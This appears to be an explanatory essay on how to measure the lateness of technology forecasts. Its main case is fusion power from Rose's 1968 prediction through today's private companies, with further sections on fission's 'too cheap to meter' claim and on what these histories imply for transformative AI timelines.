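# Technologies forecast as imminent that arrived decades late or never, and what they suggest about late transformative AI

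## What counts as a late technology, and how lateness is measured

Since the Second World War, scientists, engineers and heads of companies have several times announced that a major technology was a few years or a few decades away, only for it to arrive much later, in a reduced form, or not at all. The best-known examples are electricity from nuclear fusion (the process that powers the sun), very cheap electricity from ordinary nuclear reactors, the fast breeder reactor (which makes more nuclear fuel than it burns), machine translation, human-level artificial intelligence and the driverless car. Most of the forecasters worked in the field they were making forecasts about. This record is relevant now because some of the people who build AI expect transformative AI, which would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, within a few years.

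People act on such dates. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. *Broad Timelines*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, quotes him and explains that the date matters because most people want their plans to produce results before transformative AI, which would probably disrupt any plan that matures later. Someone who accepts 2027 therefore has grounds to skip a doctorate or spend a grant quickly. If transformative AI comes in the 2040s instead, the doctorate would have been worth doing and the grant money is gone. Investors run the same risk with complementary investments, which are profitable only if another technology arrives, such as fuel made for reactors that nobody has built yet.

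80,000 Hours (2026), a career-advice organisation, advises people to weigh the urgency of the risks against their career stage, because a new graduate and a senior official have very different leverage. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* includes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research only by the end of 2045. People working on AI safety would then have twenty more years to gather money and understanding, though they might struggle to find good uses for the money. One commenter on *Broad Timelines* thought that professionals in the field already hedge strongly against an early arrival, in which case they have a good deal to lose from a late one.

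### The terms

The definition of transformative AI is hard to apply. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who encounter it misread it, because the phrase "fourth industrial revolution" has accustomed them to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history and found a far larger change after the first industrial revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four existing definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. They separate three claims that people often confuse: that AI will irreversibly change one important domain, as nuclear weapons changed war; that it will spread through most industries, as electricity did; and that it will change human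 life on the scale of the industrial revolution.

People also use other yardsticks for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that matches people across most tasks. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, mentions two economic ones: $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world output. A forecast of "AGI by 2030" could turn out to be right by the profit test and decades too early by the growth test.

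A technology has arrived when it meets a stated threshold. Three common thresholds are a demonstration, the first commercial use, and wide use at the promised cost. For fusion, these would be a plant that shows it can deliver electricity, a plant that sells electricity as a business, and plants in many countries selling it at a competitive price. Years or decades can separate these thresholds, so a date means little unless the threshold is stated.

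The horizon of a forecast is the number of years between the making of it and the date it names. Once the technology arrives, its lateness is a subtraction:

slip = arrival year − forecast year

A technology that arrives early has a negative slip. If a technology has not arrived, its slip so far is measured to the current year and can only grow. The waiting years are the years between the date first forecast and arrival (or the present).

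Drift measures something else, the movement of the forecast date itself while people wait:

drift = (new forecast date − old forecast date) ÷ (years between the two forecasts)

A drift of 0 means the date holds. A drift of 1 means the technology stays equally far away, which is the old complaint about fusion. Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, write that magnetic fusion devices have remained 20 years from break-even for more than half a century. They are not neutral, since they favour other routes to fusion and think the magnetic one has no future in civilian power. ITER, the international fusion experiment under construction in France, has drifted less. The project began in 2006 with completion due in 2016, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) gave 2025 as the projected start-up, adding that even this looked optimistic. The date had moved nine years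 in eighteen, a drift of 0.5.

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) collected 45 published statements from 1986 to 2022 of the form "fusion is X years away" and fitted curves to them in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* Their conclusion gives the number of years remaining at four points a decade apart, and these values match their curve for a first plant feeding the grid. Adding each value to its year gives the implied arrival date, and the change in that date from one decade to the next is the drift.

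| Year | Years away | Implied date | Drift over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 | |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 | 1.9 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 | 0.95 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 | 0 |

In the 1990s the forecast date moved back by almost two years for every year that passed, and in the 2010s it did not move. The data are thin, and the curve accounts for about a third of the variation in the statements about a first plant, compared with less than a tenth for a straight line.

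Drift describes past forecasts well enough, but it is a poor way to correct a current one, because the result depends almost entirely on the period over which drift is measured. If the horizon today is H years and drift stays at d, then after t years the forecast date lies H + d·t years from today. The technology arrives when t equals H + d·t, so the wait is H ÷ (1 − d). With a drift of 0.5 the wait is twice the stated horizon, and with a drift of 1 or more the technology never arrives. The 2022 horizon of 17.8 years becomes a wait of about 350 years with the drift over the whole thirty years, 0.95, but stays at 17.8 years with the drift over the last decade.

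Forecasters should move their dates when they learn something, so drift is not a fault in itself. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* began as a guide for people who expected AGI in 2027. In February 2026 its author moved the median to the end of 2029, explaining that the quantitative predictions for 2025 had been somewhat too bullish. That is a drift above 1, but it is also an honest correction. Drift is worrying when the date moves in the same direction revision after revision, because the forecaster could then have predicted the next move and made it in advance.

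The last term is "reference class", a set of past cases similar enough to a new one for their outcomes to inform a forecast about it. Fusion, breeder reactors and similar cases are a biased reference class for transformative AI because people remember them for being late. They can help explain how lateness happens and what its consequences are, but estimating how often it happens requires a sample chosen without knowing the outcomes.

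### Scoring a forecast

The procedure has five steps, and the order matters.

1. Find the original statement, its author and its date. A quotation in a later book is only a lead. Check too that the statement is a forecast and not a target, since governments and companies set targets partly to raise money and effort.
2. Fix the threshold that the author implied, before looking up what happened.
3. Note the conditions, such as funding, and whether the author stated them at the time.
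4. Find the arrival date for that same threshold, preferably from someone other than the technology's promoters.
5. Compute the slip. If the author gave a range, the slip is a range too, and the fair headline figure comes from the latest date.

Many forecasts can't be used to measure lateness. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, tried to learn from old forecasts and largely gave up, and its report *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes the usual reasons. One is vague wording. Forecasters in 1964 expected a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991, but the decade in which this came true depends on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions. Most of the old forecasters also gave no level of confidence, so readers can't tell a firm prediction from a guess.

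When a forecast comes with probabilities, slip can be measured only from a central date, such as a median. In 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, as Muehlhauser notes. If 2036 passes without transformative AI, that forecast has no slip, because it allowed up to a 90% chance of that outcome.

### Rose's forecast of 1968

On 17 February 1968, *Science News* ran an item on David J. Rose, a fusion researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Rose said fusion was progressing so well that full-scale development could begin within five years. It might then take another 20 to 30 years to reach the power grid. Temming reproduces part of the item in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*.

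The author and the date are clear. For the threshold, moving into the grid requires at least a plant that feeds electricity to customers, which means first commercial use or, on a generous reading, a demonstration plant with a grid connection. Rose promised neither wide use nor a price. As for the dates, 1968 plus 5 plus 20 gives 1993, and 1968 plus 5 plus 30 gives 2003, so the horizon was 25 to 35 years. (If development had begun at once, the window would have opened in 1988. Using the full five years is the kinder choice.)

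*Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026), from the EU agency Fusion for Energy, finds that fusion developers have not yet delivered commercial electricity, and that no device combines high fusion performance with the duration, repeatability and integrated technology that a power plant needs. Rose's forecast therefore fails on either reading of the threshold. Because fusion power has no arrival date yet, its delay can only be given as a minimum. As of 2026, it is at least 23 years late counting from the end of his window, or 33 counting from the beginning.

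Forecasts differ on how long Rose's slip will last. Helion Energy, an American company, plans to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). If Helion met that date, the slip would be 25 to 35 years. Temming gave 2040 as the optimistic date for the first plants on the grid, which would make it 37 to 47 years. Fusion for Energy warns that many such dates are the developers' own targets, which nobody independent has validated.

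Rose's dates assume that development begins within five years, though, and the evidence suggests that it did not. *Fusion* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) reprints an article written about twenty years after fusion research began, so around the early 1970s. It puts American spending at about $30 million a year and argues that fusion need not be distant "if we move now". In a Caltech article from about the same period, the physicist Gould said that researchers could show the scientific feasibility of fusion within five years, "provided the resources for the research were available". Since researchers had yet to show feasibility, fusion had hardly entered full-scale development. Later in the 1970s, according to Nuclear News (2002), the US Energy Research and Development Administration still made its date for a demonstration plant depend on a series of test facilities being built on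 time.

Rose allowed 20 to 30 years from the start of development, so a later start would move the window later. There are at least two later candidates for the start. One is 1980, when President Carter signed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which made a demonstration plant at the turn of the century a national goal, according to the review Inference. Another is 2006, when ITER began.

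| Start of full-scale development | Window for power on the grid | Slip so far in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1973, as Rose expected | 1993–2003 | 23 to 33 years |
| 1980, the US fusion act | 2000–2010 | 16 to 26 years |
| 2006, the start of ITER | 2026–2036 | none yet |
| Has not begun | no date | cannot be scored |

So by Rose's two sentences from 1968, fusion is either a generation late or not late at all, and which row to use depends on the purpose of the score. To judge whether Rose understood the physics and engineering, the score should exclude the years in which nobody paid for the work. On the 2006 row, his estimate of 20 to 30 years is still untested. The first row is the right one for planning, because someone deciding in 1968 whether to build a career or a company around fusion needed the calendar date, and a lack of funding was one of the risks.

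Almost any failed forecast looks better once its defenders find a condition that the world did not meet, so a workable rule is to credit only the conditions that the author stated at the time. Gould stated his, and so did Miklos Porkolab, like Rose an MIT physicist, who in 2002 expected a prototype reactor in 30 to 40 years and a commercial one by mid-century "with adequate federal funding", according to MIT News. Rose, at least in the excerpt, predicted that development could begin soon and did not mention money, so under this rule the late start counts as part of his error.

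Porkolab's statement also allows a rough estimate of drift. The middle of the forecast window moved from 1998 for Rose to 2037 for Porkolab's prototype, which is 39 years in 34, a drift of about 1.1. Using Porkolab's date for a commercial reactor, about 2050, the drift is about 1.5. Neither threshold matches Rose's wording exactly, so one can say only that the date moved later at least as fast as time passed.

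### Errors in the record

The Rose item shows a common problem, which is that the wording is the magazine's. An ellipsis separates the excerpt's two sentences, "could" and "might" soften both, and the heading above them reads "Power within 30 years". A reader who saw only the heading would expect fusion by 1998, five years before the end of the window in the text. Rose's forecast could therefore be reported as either 23 or 28 years late.

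Misattributed quotations do more damage, and it can also be unclear what a famous phrase referred to. Historians still dispute what kind of reactor Lewis Strauss had in mind in 1954 when he spoke of electricity "too cheap to meter". Jokes counted as forecasts are a subtler problem. By a rough count, a dozen of the 45 statements that Takeda and colleagues collected are versions of the quip that fusion is always 30 (or 40, or 50) years away. They recorded one book as a forecast of 50 years although, by their own summary, it sets out to dispel that idea. They argue that writers who repeat a number probably share the sentiment, but this is doubtful when the writer is arguing against it. Nearly all the quips are in the statements about commercial plants, so the figures for a first plant on the grid are more reliable.

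Thresholds also change after the event, sometimes because scorers misread the forecast. In 1975 a forecaster described the set of antennas that would serve deep-space communication in 1985. A study that Open Philanthropy commissioned scored this as wrong by 13 years because the antennas were already in place in 1972. The forecaster had described the situation in 1985, but the scorers looked for when it first occurred. The same study included a correct forecast that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in the year 2000. Lists of late technologies leave out such forecasts because lateness can be measured only against a predicted arrival.

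Even a threshold agreed in advance can fail to settle whether a technology has arrived. *When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?* (Mati_Roy, 2020) was posted on the forecasting site Metaculus in July 2020 and drew forecasts from 138 people. The site closed the question in December 2022 with the result "Ambiguous".

At the extreme, some predictions give a date but nothing to check. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe how the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and concluded in 1909 that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. They argue that today's disagreement over whether AGI will transform society is also mostly a disagreement about how technology has changed in the past. If they are right, errors in the historical record lead directly to errors in AI forecasts.

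### Cases still open

Fusion has not arrived, and neither has transformative AI. Open cases distort any average, and they do it in a predictable direction.

In a hypothetical set of five technologies, three arrived 0, 4 and 10 years late, and two have not arrived and are 23 and 40 years late so far. The average delay for the three that arrived is 4.7 years, which is misleadingly low because it leaves out the two worst cases. Including them raises the average to 15.4 years, but this is only a minimum, and it will rise every year until both arrive. If one of them never arrives, there is no average. The median, the middle value of the five, is 10 years, and it will stay at 10 however long the last two take, because both are already later than that. The median can be used as long as more than half of the technologies have arrived and the rest are already later than the middle value. Otherwise,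 the delay should be reported as "at least" a given number of years.

Recent forecasts cause the opposite problem. Studies that follow forecasters for a limited time can score only the questions that have come due. Open Philanthropy points out that when Philip Tetlock published his long study of expert political judgement in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. A forecast whose date lies ahead is not yet a success or a failure, and one whose date passed two years ago cannot yet be ten years late. Counting the latter as "less than ten years late" makes the whole set look more punctual than it may turn out to be.

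A simple remedy is to choose a length of delay first and then count only forecasts whose target dates are at least that long ago. To measure in 2026 how often technologies arrive more than ten years late, one would count only forecasts for 2016 or earlier, regardless of outcome. Rose's forecast qualifies. Forecasts of driverless cars for 2020 will qualify in 2030, and Amodei's will qualify in 2037 if its date is taken to be 2027.

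## Fusion power since the 1950s

Rose's 1968 forecast gave a single window for fusion power, but a fusion plant has to do four things, and each could come at a different time: confine very hot fuel, get more energy out of the fuel than it puts in, make its own tritium, and sell electricity at a price people will pay.

The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen whose nuclei fuse into helium and release a neutron. At the required temperature, about 100 million degrees, the mixture is a plasma, a gas of charged particles that cools at once if it touches a wall. Most researchers hold it in a magnetic field, usually inside a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak. Others compress a pellet of fuel with lasers so quickly that it burns before it flies apart.

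Physicists call the ratio of fusion energy to heating energy the gain, and a gain of 1 break-even. A power plant needs a much higher gain. Suppose that the heaters turn half of their electricity into heat in the plasma, and that the plant turns 40% of all its heat into electricity. Each unit of heating then takes 2 units of electricity. At a gain of 4, the plant collects 5 units of heat and makes 2 units of electricity, just enough to run the heaters. For the heaters to use only a fifth of the output, the gain has to be 24. The Joint European Torus (JET) in England set the magnetic fusion record of 0.63 in 1997, and Rafelski and Steinmetz note that nobody has beaten it in nearly three decades.

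Tritium has a half-life of about 12 years and hardly exists in nature, so a fusion plant must make its own by letting neutrons strike lithium around the plasma. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, so the plant can afford to lose very few neutrons. Rafelski and Steinmetz estimate that each neutron must yield at least 1.05 new tritium nuclei to cover decay and losses. They estimate that a one-gigawatt plant would use about 160 kg of tritium a year, while the largest laboratory stock they list is 90 grams. The neutrons also carry about 80% of the energy, so the structure that breeds the fuel must collect most of the heat and survive the bombardment.

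### From the 1950s to the plan of 1976

American, British and Soviet physicists began working on fusion in secret in the early 1950s. The hydrogen bomb came quickly, and many expected controlled fusion to follow. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted there that researchers would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. By 1958 plasma had proved so hard to confine that the three countries declassified their work, as *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) recounts.

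Bhabha's forecast set a loose threshold for success. If a few seconds of power count, fusion met it about 20 years late, in the mid-1990s, when JET and the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton had produced over 10 megawatts. If the fuel has to return more energy than it received, fusion met it 47 years late, in 2022. Dean attributes the early disappointment to the plasma being much harder to contain than scientists had hoped.

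The energy crisis of the 1970s brought larger budgets and a much more careful forecast. The US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) contains five funding paths, each with its own date for a demonstration reactor.

| Funding path | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Level-of-effort research | might never be built | no total |
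| Moderately expanding | early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Aggressive (the reference case) | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Accelerated | early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Maximum effective effort | around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The three middle paths cost about the same. The slowest of them costs the most because it builds roughly the same machines as the faster ones but has to run its laboratories for longer. Speed becomes expensive only on the last path, where ERDA would have built many more machines at the same time.

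The reference case included four tokamaks: TFTR in 1981, an ignition test reactor around 1985, an experimental reactor making net electricity in 1991, and the demonstration reactor in 1998. Funding for each of the last two would start in the year the previous machine was finished, leaving almost no time to learn from running one machine before paying for the next. ERDA allowed for one kind of delay. If managers put off choosing the test reactor from 1979 to 1983, the demonstration reactor would slip from 1998 to 2004.

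The planners wrote that their plan depended mainly on other people's decisions about how much the country needed fusion, how seriously it intended to get it and how much it would spend.

### The plan of 1990

Congress adopted ERDA's goal in the fusion act of 1980, which Dean describes as a 20-year, $20 billion effort. The act became law in October, just as the energy crisis was ending. Ronald Reagan took office three months later, and the government never carried out the act.

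Ten years later the Energy Secretary asked a committee of scientists and industrialists for a new policy. The Fusion Policy Advisory Committee's *Final Report* (1990) set goals of a demonstration plant by 2025 and a commercial plant by 2040. The committee called this programme aggressive but attainable, and wanted the total fusion budget, including military laser research, to reach about $1 billion a year. It too set a condition, warning that without the first increases for new facilities, fusion "would remain only a research effort without reasonably-timed energy objectives".

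A forecast made in 1976 put the demonstration reactor 22 years away, in 1998, and one made in 1990 put it 35 years away, in 2025. The year 2025 passed without one, so the 1990 forecast is at least a year late. Its date for commercial power cannot be checked until 2040.

### Was fusion a sum of money away?

Many fusion researchers defend this record by saying that fusion needed a certain amount of money and never received it. The budgets largely support them. In ERDA's reference case, spending in 1990 would have been $746 million in 1978 dollars. Dean gives the actual magnetic fusion budget for that year as $318 million. Consumer prices had about doubled since 1978, so this was worth roughly $160 million in 1978 dollars, or about a fifth of the plan.

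The 1990 plan fared little better. The committee wanted $620 million for magnetic fusion in 1996, but Congress approved $244 million for that year and $225 million for 1997. The US never built the large machine that was supposed to follow TFTR, and every later step in ERDA's plan depended on it.

On this view the forecasters of 1976 were right. They warned that a practical fusion system might never appear if research spending was set at an arbitrary level, and the US chose something close to that kind of funding. If a forecast is judged together with the conditions stated at the time, the 1998 date did not slip, because the US never met the condition. Dean makes this case with a chart of planned and actual budgets. He chaired the group that wrote the 1976 plan, so he is defending his own forecast.

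I think the argument explains much of the American delay, but other evidence weakens it as an account of fusion in general.

ERDA estimated in 1976 that the US accounted for about a third of the world's fusion effort. By 1990, according to the Fusion Policy Advisory Committee, the European Community was spending more on magnetic fusion than the US, and Japan was spending the same amount as the US, but neither Europe nor Japan has built a demonstration reactor.

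Estimates of the time needed also grew, and budgets only partly explain why. ERDA's moderately expanding path would have cost an average of about $580 million a year and produced a demonstration reactor in 2005, 29 years after the plan. The 1990 committee asked for about $1 billion a year, or about $500 million in 1978 dollars, and estimated 35 years, even though it had fourteen more years of results and three large tokamaks were already running. The comparison is rough, since the 1990 figure included military work and covered only seven years, but the remaining work seems to have looked larger once people knew more about it.

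ITER's lateness is even harder to blame on a lack of money. The design dates from the late 1980s, and Dean says that the partners failed to start construction in the 1990s mostly for financial reasons. Congress, impatient with that delay, cut American funding and then took the US out of the project in 1998. But once the project began in 2006, it had a great deal of money. Rafelski and Steinmetz claim that its cost is arguably a few times that of all other fusion work ever done. They are critics of ITER, but nobody disputes that it is late, and its schedule now runs to 2039. They also argue that ITER held back rival approaches by absorbing so much money and talent. If so, the spending on ITER delayed fusion.

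Lack of money accounts for some of the trouble with materials. In 1997 a presidential advisory panel complained that a budget of about $230 million left no room for serious American work on materials that stay low in radioactivity under neutron bombardment. In 2026, developing materials that can withstand the neutrons is still among the companies' biggest challenges, and tritium breeding remains an unsolved engineering problem. A larger budget would have let researchers start on these problems earlier, but nobody knows how long they would have taken to solve.

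The 1990 committee expected fusion fuel to be cheap but the plants to be expensive, and thought electricity from fusion would probably cost more than electricity from coal or fission. It hoped safety and environmental rules would close the gap. (Fission itself had turned out far more expensive than its promoters forecast.) So even a fully funded programme that met its dates could have produced a working plant that few utilities wanted to buy.

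Funding and progress affect each other. Congress funded fusion when oil was scarce, lost interest when oil was cheap, and cut budgets partly because the machines were late. A forecast that assumes 20 years of steady political support includes a prediction about politics, and in this case that prediction was wrong.

### Forty years of "X years away"

The statements that Takeda and colleagues collected show how scientists' own forecast dates changed, regardless of official plans. The team searched three databases for phrases such as "years away", included reports and magazine articles as well as journal papers, and sorted each statement by hand as a forecast of either a first plant on the grid or a commercial plant. They say they could not make the search systematic. The 45 publications contain 23 dated statements about a first plant and 26 about a commercial one, since some gave both.

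They fitted a straight line and a curve to each group. On the straight lines, the forecast time remaining fell by 2.5 years per decade for the first plant and 4.3 for the commercial plant. The forecast dates therefore drifted later by 0.75 years per calendar year for the first plant and about 0.57 for the commercial one. Neither slope is statistically significant (p = 0.21 and 0.17), so chance could easily have produced them.

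On the better-fitting curves, forecasts were most pessimistic about a first plant in 2006, when it was put 29.2 years away, and about a commercial plant in 2001, when it was put 53 years away. Between 2002 and 2022 the forecast wait for a first plant shrank by about ten years, but the forecast date still moved ten years later, a drift of about half a year per year. Takeda and colleagues conclude that progress is accelerating, and partly credit private companies. Takeda has held a post at a fusion company as well as a university post, and the paper openly states that its author "would like to believe" in the companies' contribution.

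How much can a reader get from these fits? For a first plant, the curve can be rearranged as

years away = 29.2 − 0.047 × (year − 2006.4)²

which reaches zero in about 2031. The straight line through the same 23 statements reaches zero in about 2105. The choice between two simple shapes moves the arrival date by more than 70 years. The lines also put the first commercial plant in about 2100, a few years before the first plant of any kind, which is impossible.

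The data behind the curve are weaker than the formula suggests. Only one of the 23 statements is from before 2000, so there is almost no data to support the drift of 1.9 that the curve implies for the 1990s. One entry for 2020 is the date when researchers hoped to sustain a burning plasma, a physics result that doesn't require a power plant. Several of the short distances after 2020 are targets that companies or governments set for themselves.

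Rafelski and Steinmetz made a similar chart in 2026, using predictions from 1986 to 2025 compiled by others. They plotted the predicted date of success against the year of the prediction and drew straight lines through the forecasts for demonstration and commercial fusion. Each line implies that fusion will arrive in the year when the predicted date equals the date of the prediction. Rafelski and Steinmetz infer that a conventional magnetic reactor will not be available in the foreseeable future. Takeda and colleagues found acceleration in similar data, and each group's interpretation suits the approach to fusion that it favours.

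I would put more weight on the official plans because each had an author, a threshold and a date, though there are very few of them.

| Plan | Type of plant | Date | Years away | Drift since the previous plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERDA, 1976 | demonstration | 1998 | 22 | |
| Fusion Policy Advisory Committee, 1990 | demonstration | 2025 | 35 | 1.9 |
| US National Academies, 2021 | pilot | 2040 | 19 | 0.5 |

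The last row comes from an article in Takeda's sample and is for a pilot plant, which is an easier goal than a demonstration plant, so the true drift since 1990 is probably higher than 0.5. Over the whole 45 years, the forecast date moved by 42 years.

### The waiting years and the ignition result

The American fusion programme changed from an energy programme to a science programme. In the 1980s managers protected the tokamak by cutting other magnetic designs, which many scientists resented because they doubted that a tokamak could ever be an economical power plant. After the budget cuts of the mid-1990s, the Department of Energy closed the TFTR tokamak and moved fusion from its energy account to its science account. The restructured programme had no target date for a demonstration plant. In 1999 the White House official who examined the fusion budget told researchers that his office judged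 them as scientists, by the same criteria as high-energy physics.

This was a retreat, but the money had helped researchers build up plasma physics as a field. Their theories and computer models made better machines possible, and the confinement of plasma in tokamaks improved greatly. Fusion work has also had industrial by-products. For example, the fusion company Helion is developing high-power semiconductors that also have uses in medicine, water treatment and defence, according to UA.News' *Helion receives $175 million for semiconductors and another $50 million in investment*.

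The American military funded laser fusion for nuclear weapons research, and Dean says that it did considerably better than magnetic fusion. That makes it a useful test of the argument about money. The 1990 committee thought that researchers could probably ignite a fuel pellet by about 2000 if the Livermore laboratory in California upgraded its existing laser early. In 2004 Dean gave the target date as around 2010, using the National Ignition Facility, a multi-billion-dollar laser then under construction at Livermore. Ignition came there in 2022, about 22 years after the first forecast date and 12 years after the second.

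In the experiment, laser beams heated the inside wall of a small container, which gave off X-rays that crushed a capsule of deuterium and tritium. The fuel released more energy than the laser light had delivered. This was the first gain above 1 in a laboratory, after a wait of about 70 years. But this gain does not account for the much larger amount of electricity that the lasers used. A power plant's lasers would also have to fire more than once a second, and Rafelski and Steinmetz say that lasers that can do this at the necessary energy do not exist yet.

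### The companies

Private investors have since taken over much of the funding. World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026) reports the latest survey by the Fusion Industry Association, a trade body. The 56 companies in the survey raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, and $14.24 billion over six years. American consumer prices have risen about fivefold since 1978, so last year's total was worth about $900 million in 1978 dollars. ERDA's reference case put spending at $879 million in 1988, its most expensive year before 1990. Fusion is now raising money at about the rate the planners of 1976 wanted, but the money is split among 56 companies with competing designs.

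Cyprus Mail's *Global fusion energy investments hit record $4.48 billion* (2026) reports that Andrew Holland, the association's head, attributes much of this enthusiasm to the electricity that data centres and AI will need. That demand is also a forecast.

In the same survey, 71% of the companies expected to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s, according to Tomorrow's World Today's *Nuclear Fusion Industry Raises Nearly $4.5 Billion in 2026* (2026). Four years earlier, three out of four had expected to generate fusion power during the 2030s. The two shares are similar, but the companies' expected dates could have slipped by several years and still fallen within the decade. Funding was the biggest short-term problem for 67% of the companies. The companies estimated that a working plant would cost an average of $2.7 billion to build, so the money they have raised in six years would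 pay for about five plants.

The public programme expects a much longer wait. EUROfusion, the European research consortium, does not expect commercial plants descended from ITER before the 2060s, according to TecnoAndroid's *Fusione nucleare, Helion venderà energia a Microsoft già nel 2028*. The public and private forecasts differ by about 30 years, which is as long as the wait that most of the forecasts predicted.

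Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of MIT, is the best-funded of the companies in these reports. It has raised $4 billion since 2018, including $1 billion that Proctor reported in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* (2026). It is building a smaller tokamak with much stronger magnets. According to Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura* (2026), its experimental machine, SPARC, is nearly complete, and the company expects to switch it on in 2027 and connect a power plant in Virginia to the grid in the early 2030s. It has already ordered magnet tape for that plant, before SPARC has shown that the design works. Shankland claims in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (2026), a post on the company's blog, that SPARC will be the second machine in the world to produce more fusion energy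 than it takes in.

Helion has promised the earliest dates and has begun to miss them. It compresses pulses of plasma and plans to draw electricity straight from the changing magnetic field, without a steam turbine. *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that the company first said its prototype, Polaris, would demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024. That year passed, and Helion has since replaced the goal with "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which a machine could do while consuming far more power than it makes. Helion explained that "net electricity" was a poorly defined term. Polaris has made progress. In February 2026 the company announced measurable deuterium-tritium fusion and a plasma of 150 million degrees, as OKDIARIO's *Hasta 175 millones de dólares para fabricar chips en casa* reports.

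Some physicists doubt that the design can work at all. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a reactor like Polaris probably would not produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. Helion's design requires the fuel's ions to stay much hotter than its electrons, but Karl Lackner found that they probably would not in a power plant. Helion replies that it can recover electricity far more efficiently than past estimates assumed, and before the ions cool.

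Investors are still funding fusion. Helion is valued at $15.5 billion, and in September it increased its latest funding round to $500 million, as Stiffler reported in *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (2026). The total it has raised is unclear. Neuhauser reports $1.5 billion and UA.News more than $3.2 billion. In October the US Department of Commerce signed a letter of intent to invest up to $175 million more in exchange for a non-voting stake. The money is for semiconductors that will not be ready in time for Orion, the plant Helion is building in Washington state to supply Microsoft.

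Helion's Orion plant was due to start producing electricity by 2028. The company removed that prediction from its website this year and now promises "initial operations" in 2028, without defining the term. "We will not, in no universe, have 50 megawatts hit full operation in 2028," its public affairs director, Jackie Siebens, told a conference this summer. Full power will come in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. Siebens says the contract with Microsoft requires the plant to be connected to the grid and to begin operations by the end of 2028. It is unclear whether the plant must also supply any electricity by then, and Microsoft declined to comment.

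## Cheap electricity from nuclear fission

Nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium, met early forecasts for its capacity. In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, projected that the US would have 5 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1970 and 40 by 1980. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large reactor. The country had 5.0 gigawatts at the end of 1970 and 39.8 at the end of 1976, so the first forecast was on time and the second came true about four years early. Utilities bought reactors because they believed the electricity would be cheap, but fission never reached wide use at the promised cost.

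### "Too cheap to meter"

On 16 September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers in New York that their children could expect to have "electrical energy too cheap to meter" at home. He also expected those children to know famine only as history and to live far longer than their parents. He gave no date and named no source of energy. He had told the audience that a serious government body should not make predictions, and that he was speaking for himself.

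Defenders of the nuclear industry have long argued that Strauss meant fusion. In 1980 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, noted that the AEC's fusion programme was still secret in 1954, so he could not have named it. His son and former AEC staff supported this reading. Thomas Wellock, historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* that he found no support for it in Strauss's papers. Strauss's staff had suggested topics from the civilian reactor programme, and the speech was about fission. A few days later a radio panel asked Strauss about commercial power from atomic piles, an early name for fission reactors. He repeated the prediction and added that the day might be close at hand. When he revealed the fusion programme in August 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

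The electricity industry disliked the phrase. The president of a Cleveland utility called it a myth, because fuel was a small part of a customer's bill, and the trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a delusion. General Electric's research director, C. G. Suits, had said in 1951 that atomic power was expensive and would probably stay so for a long time. *Atomic Myths, Radioactive Realities* (Makhijani, 2004) quotes Suits and adds that even with free nuclear fuel, homes and small businesses would still have paid 85% of their bills, mostly for generating equipment and power lines. Makhijani heads an institute that opposes nuclear power, but the Cleveland executive had made the same point about fuel in the 1950s.

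A more generous reading is that Strauss meant electricity would be unmetered, not free. New York did not meter household water in 1954, and Strauss compared electricity with water on the radio. Terzic (2018), in *Is power ever too cheap to meter?*, estimates that nuclear fuel might have made up 1.6 to 2% of a household bill, about as much as the cost of metering, so a utility could sensibly have charged a flat fee. But customers on a flat fee have little reason to limit their use, so the utility would have had to build more reactors, which are the expensive part of nuclear power.

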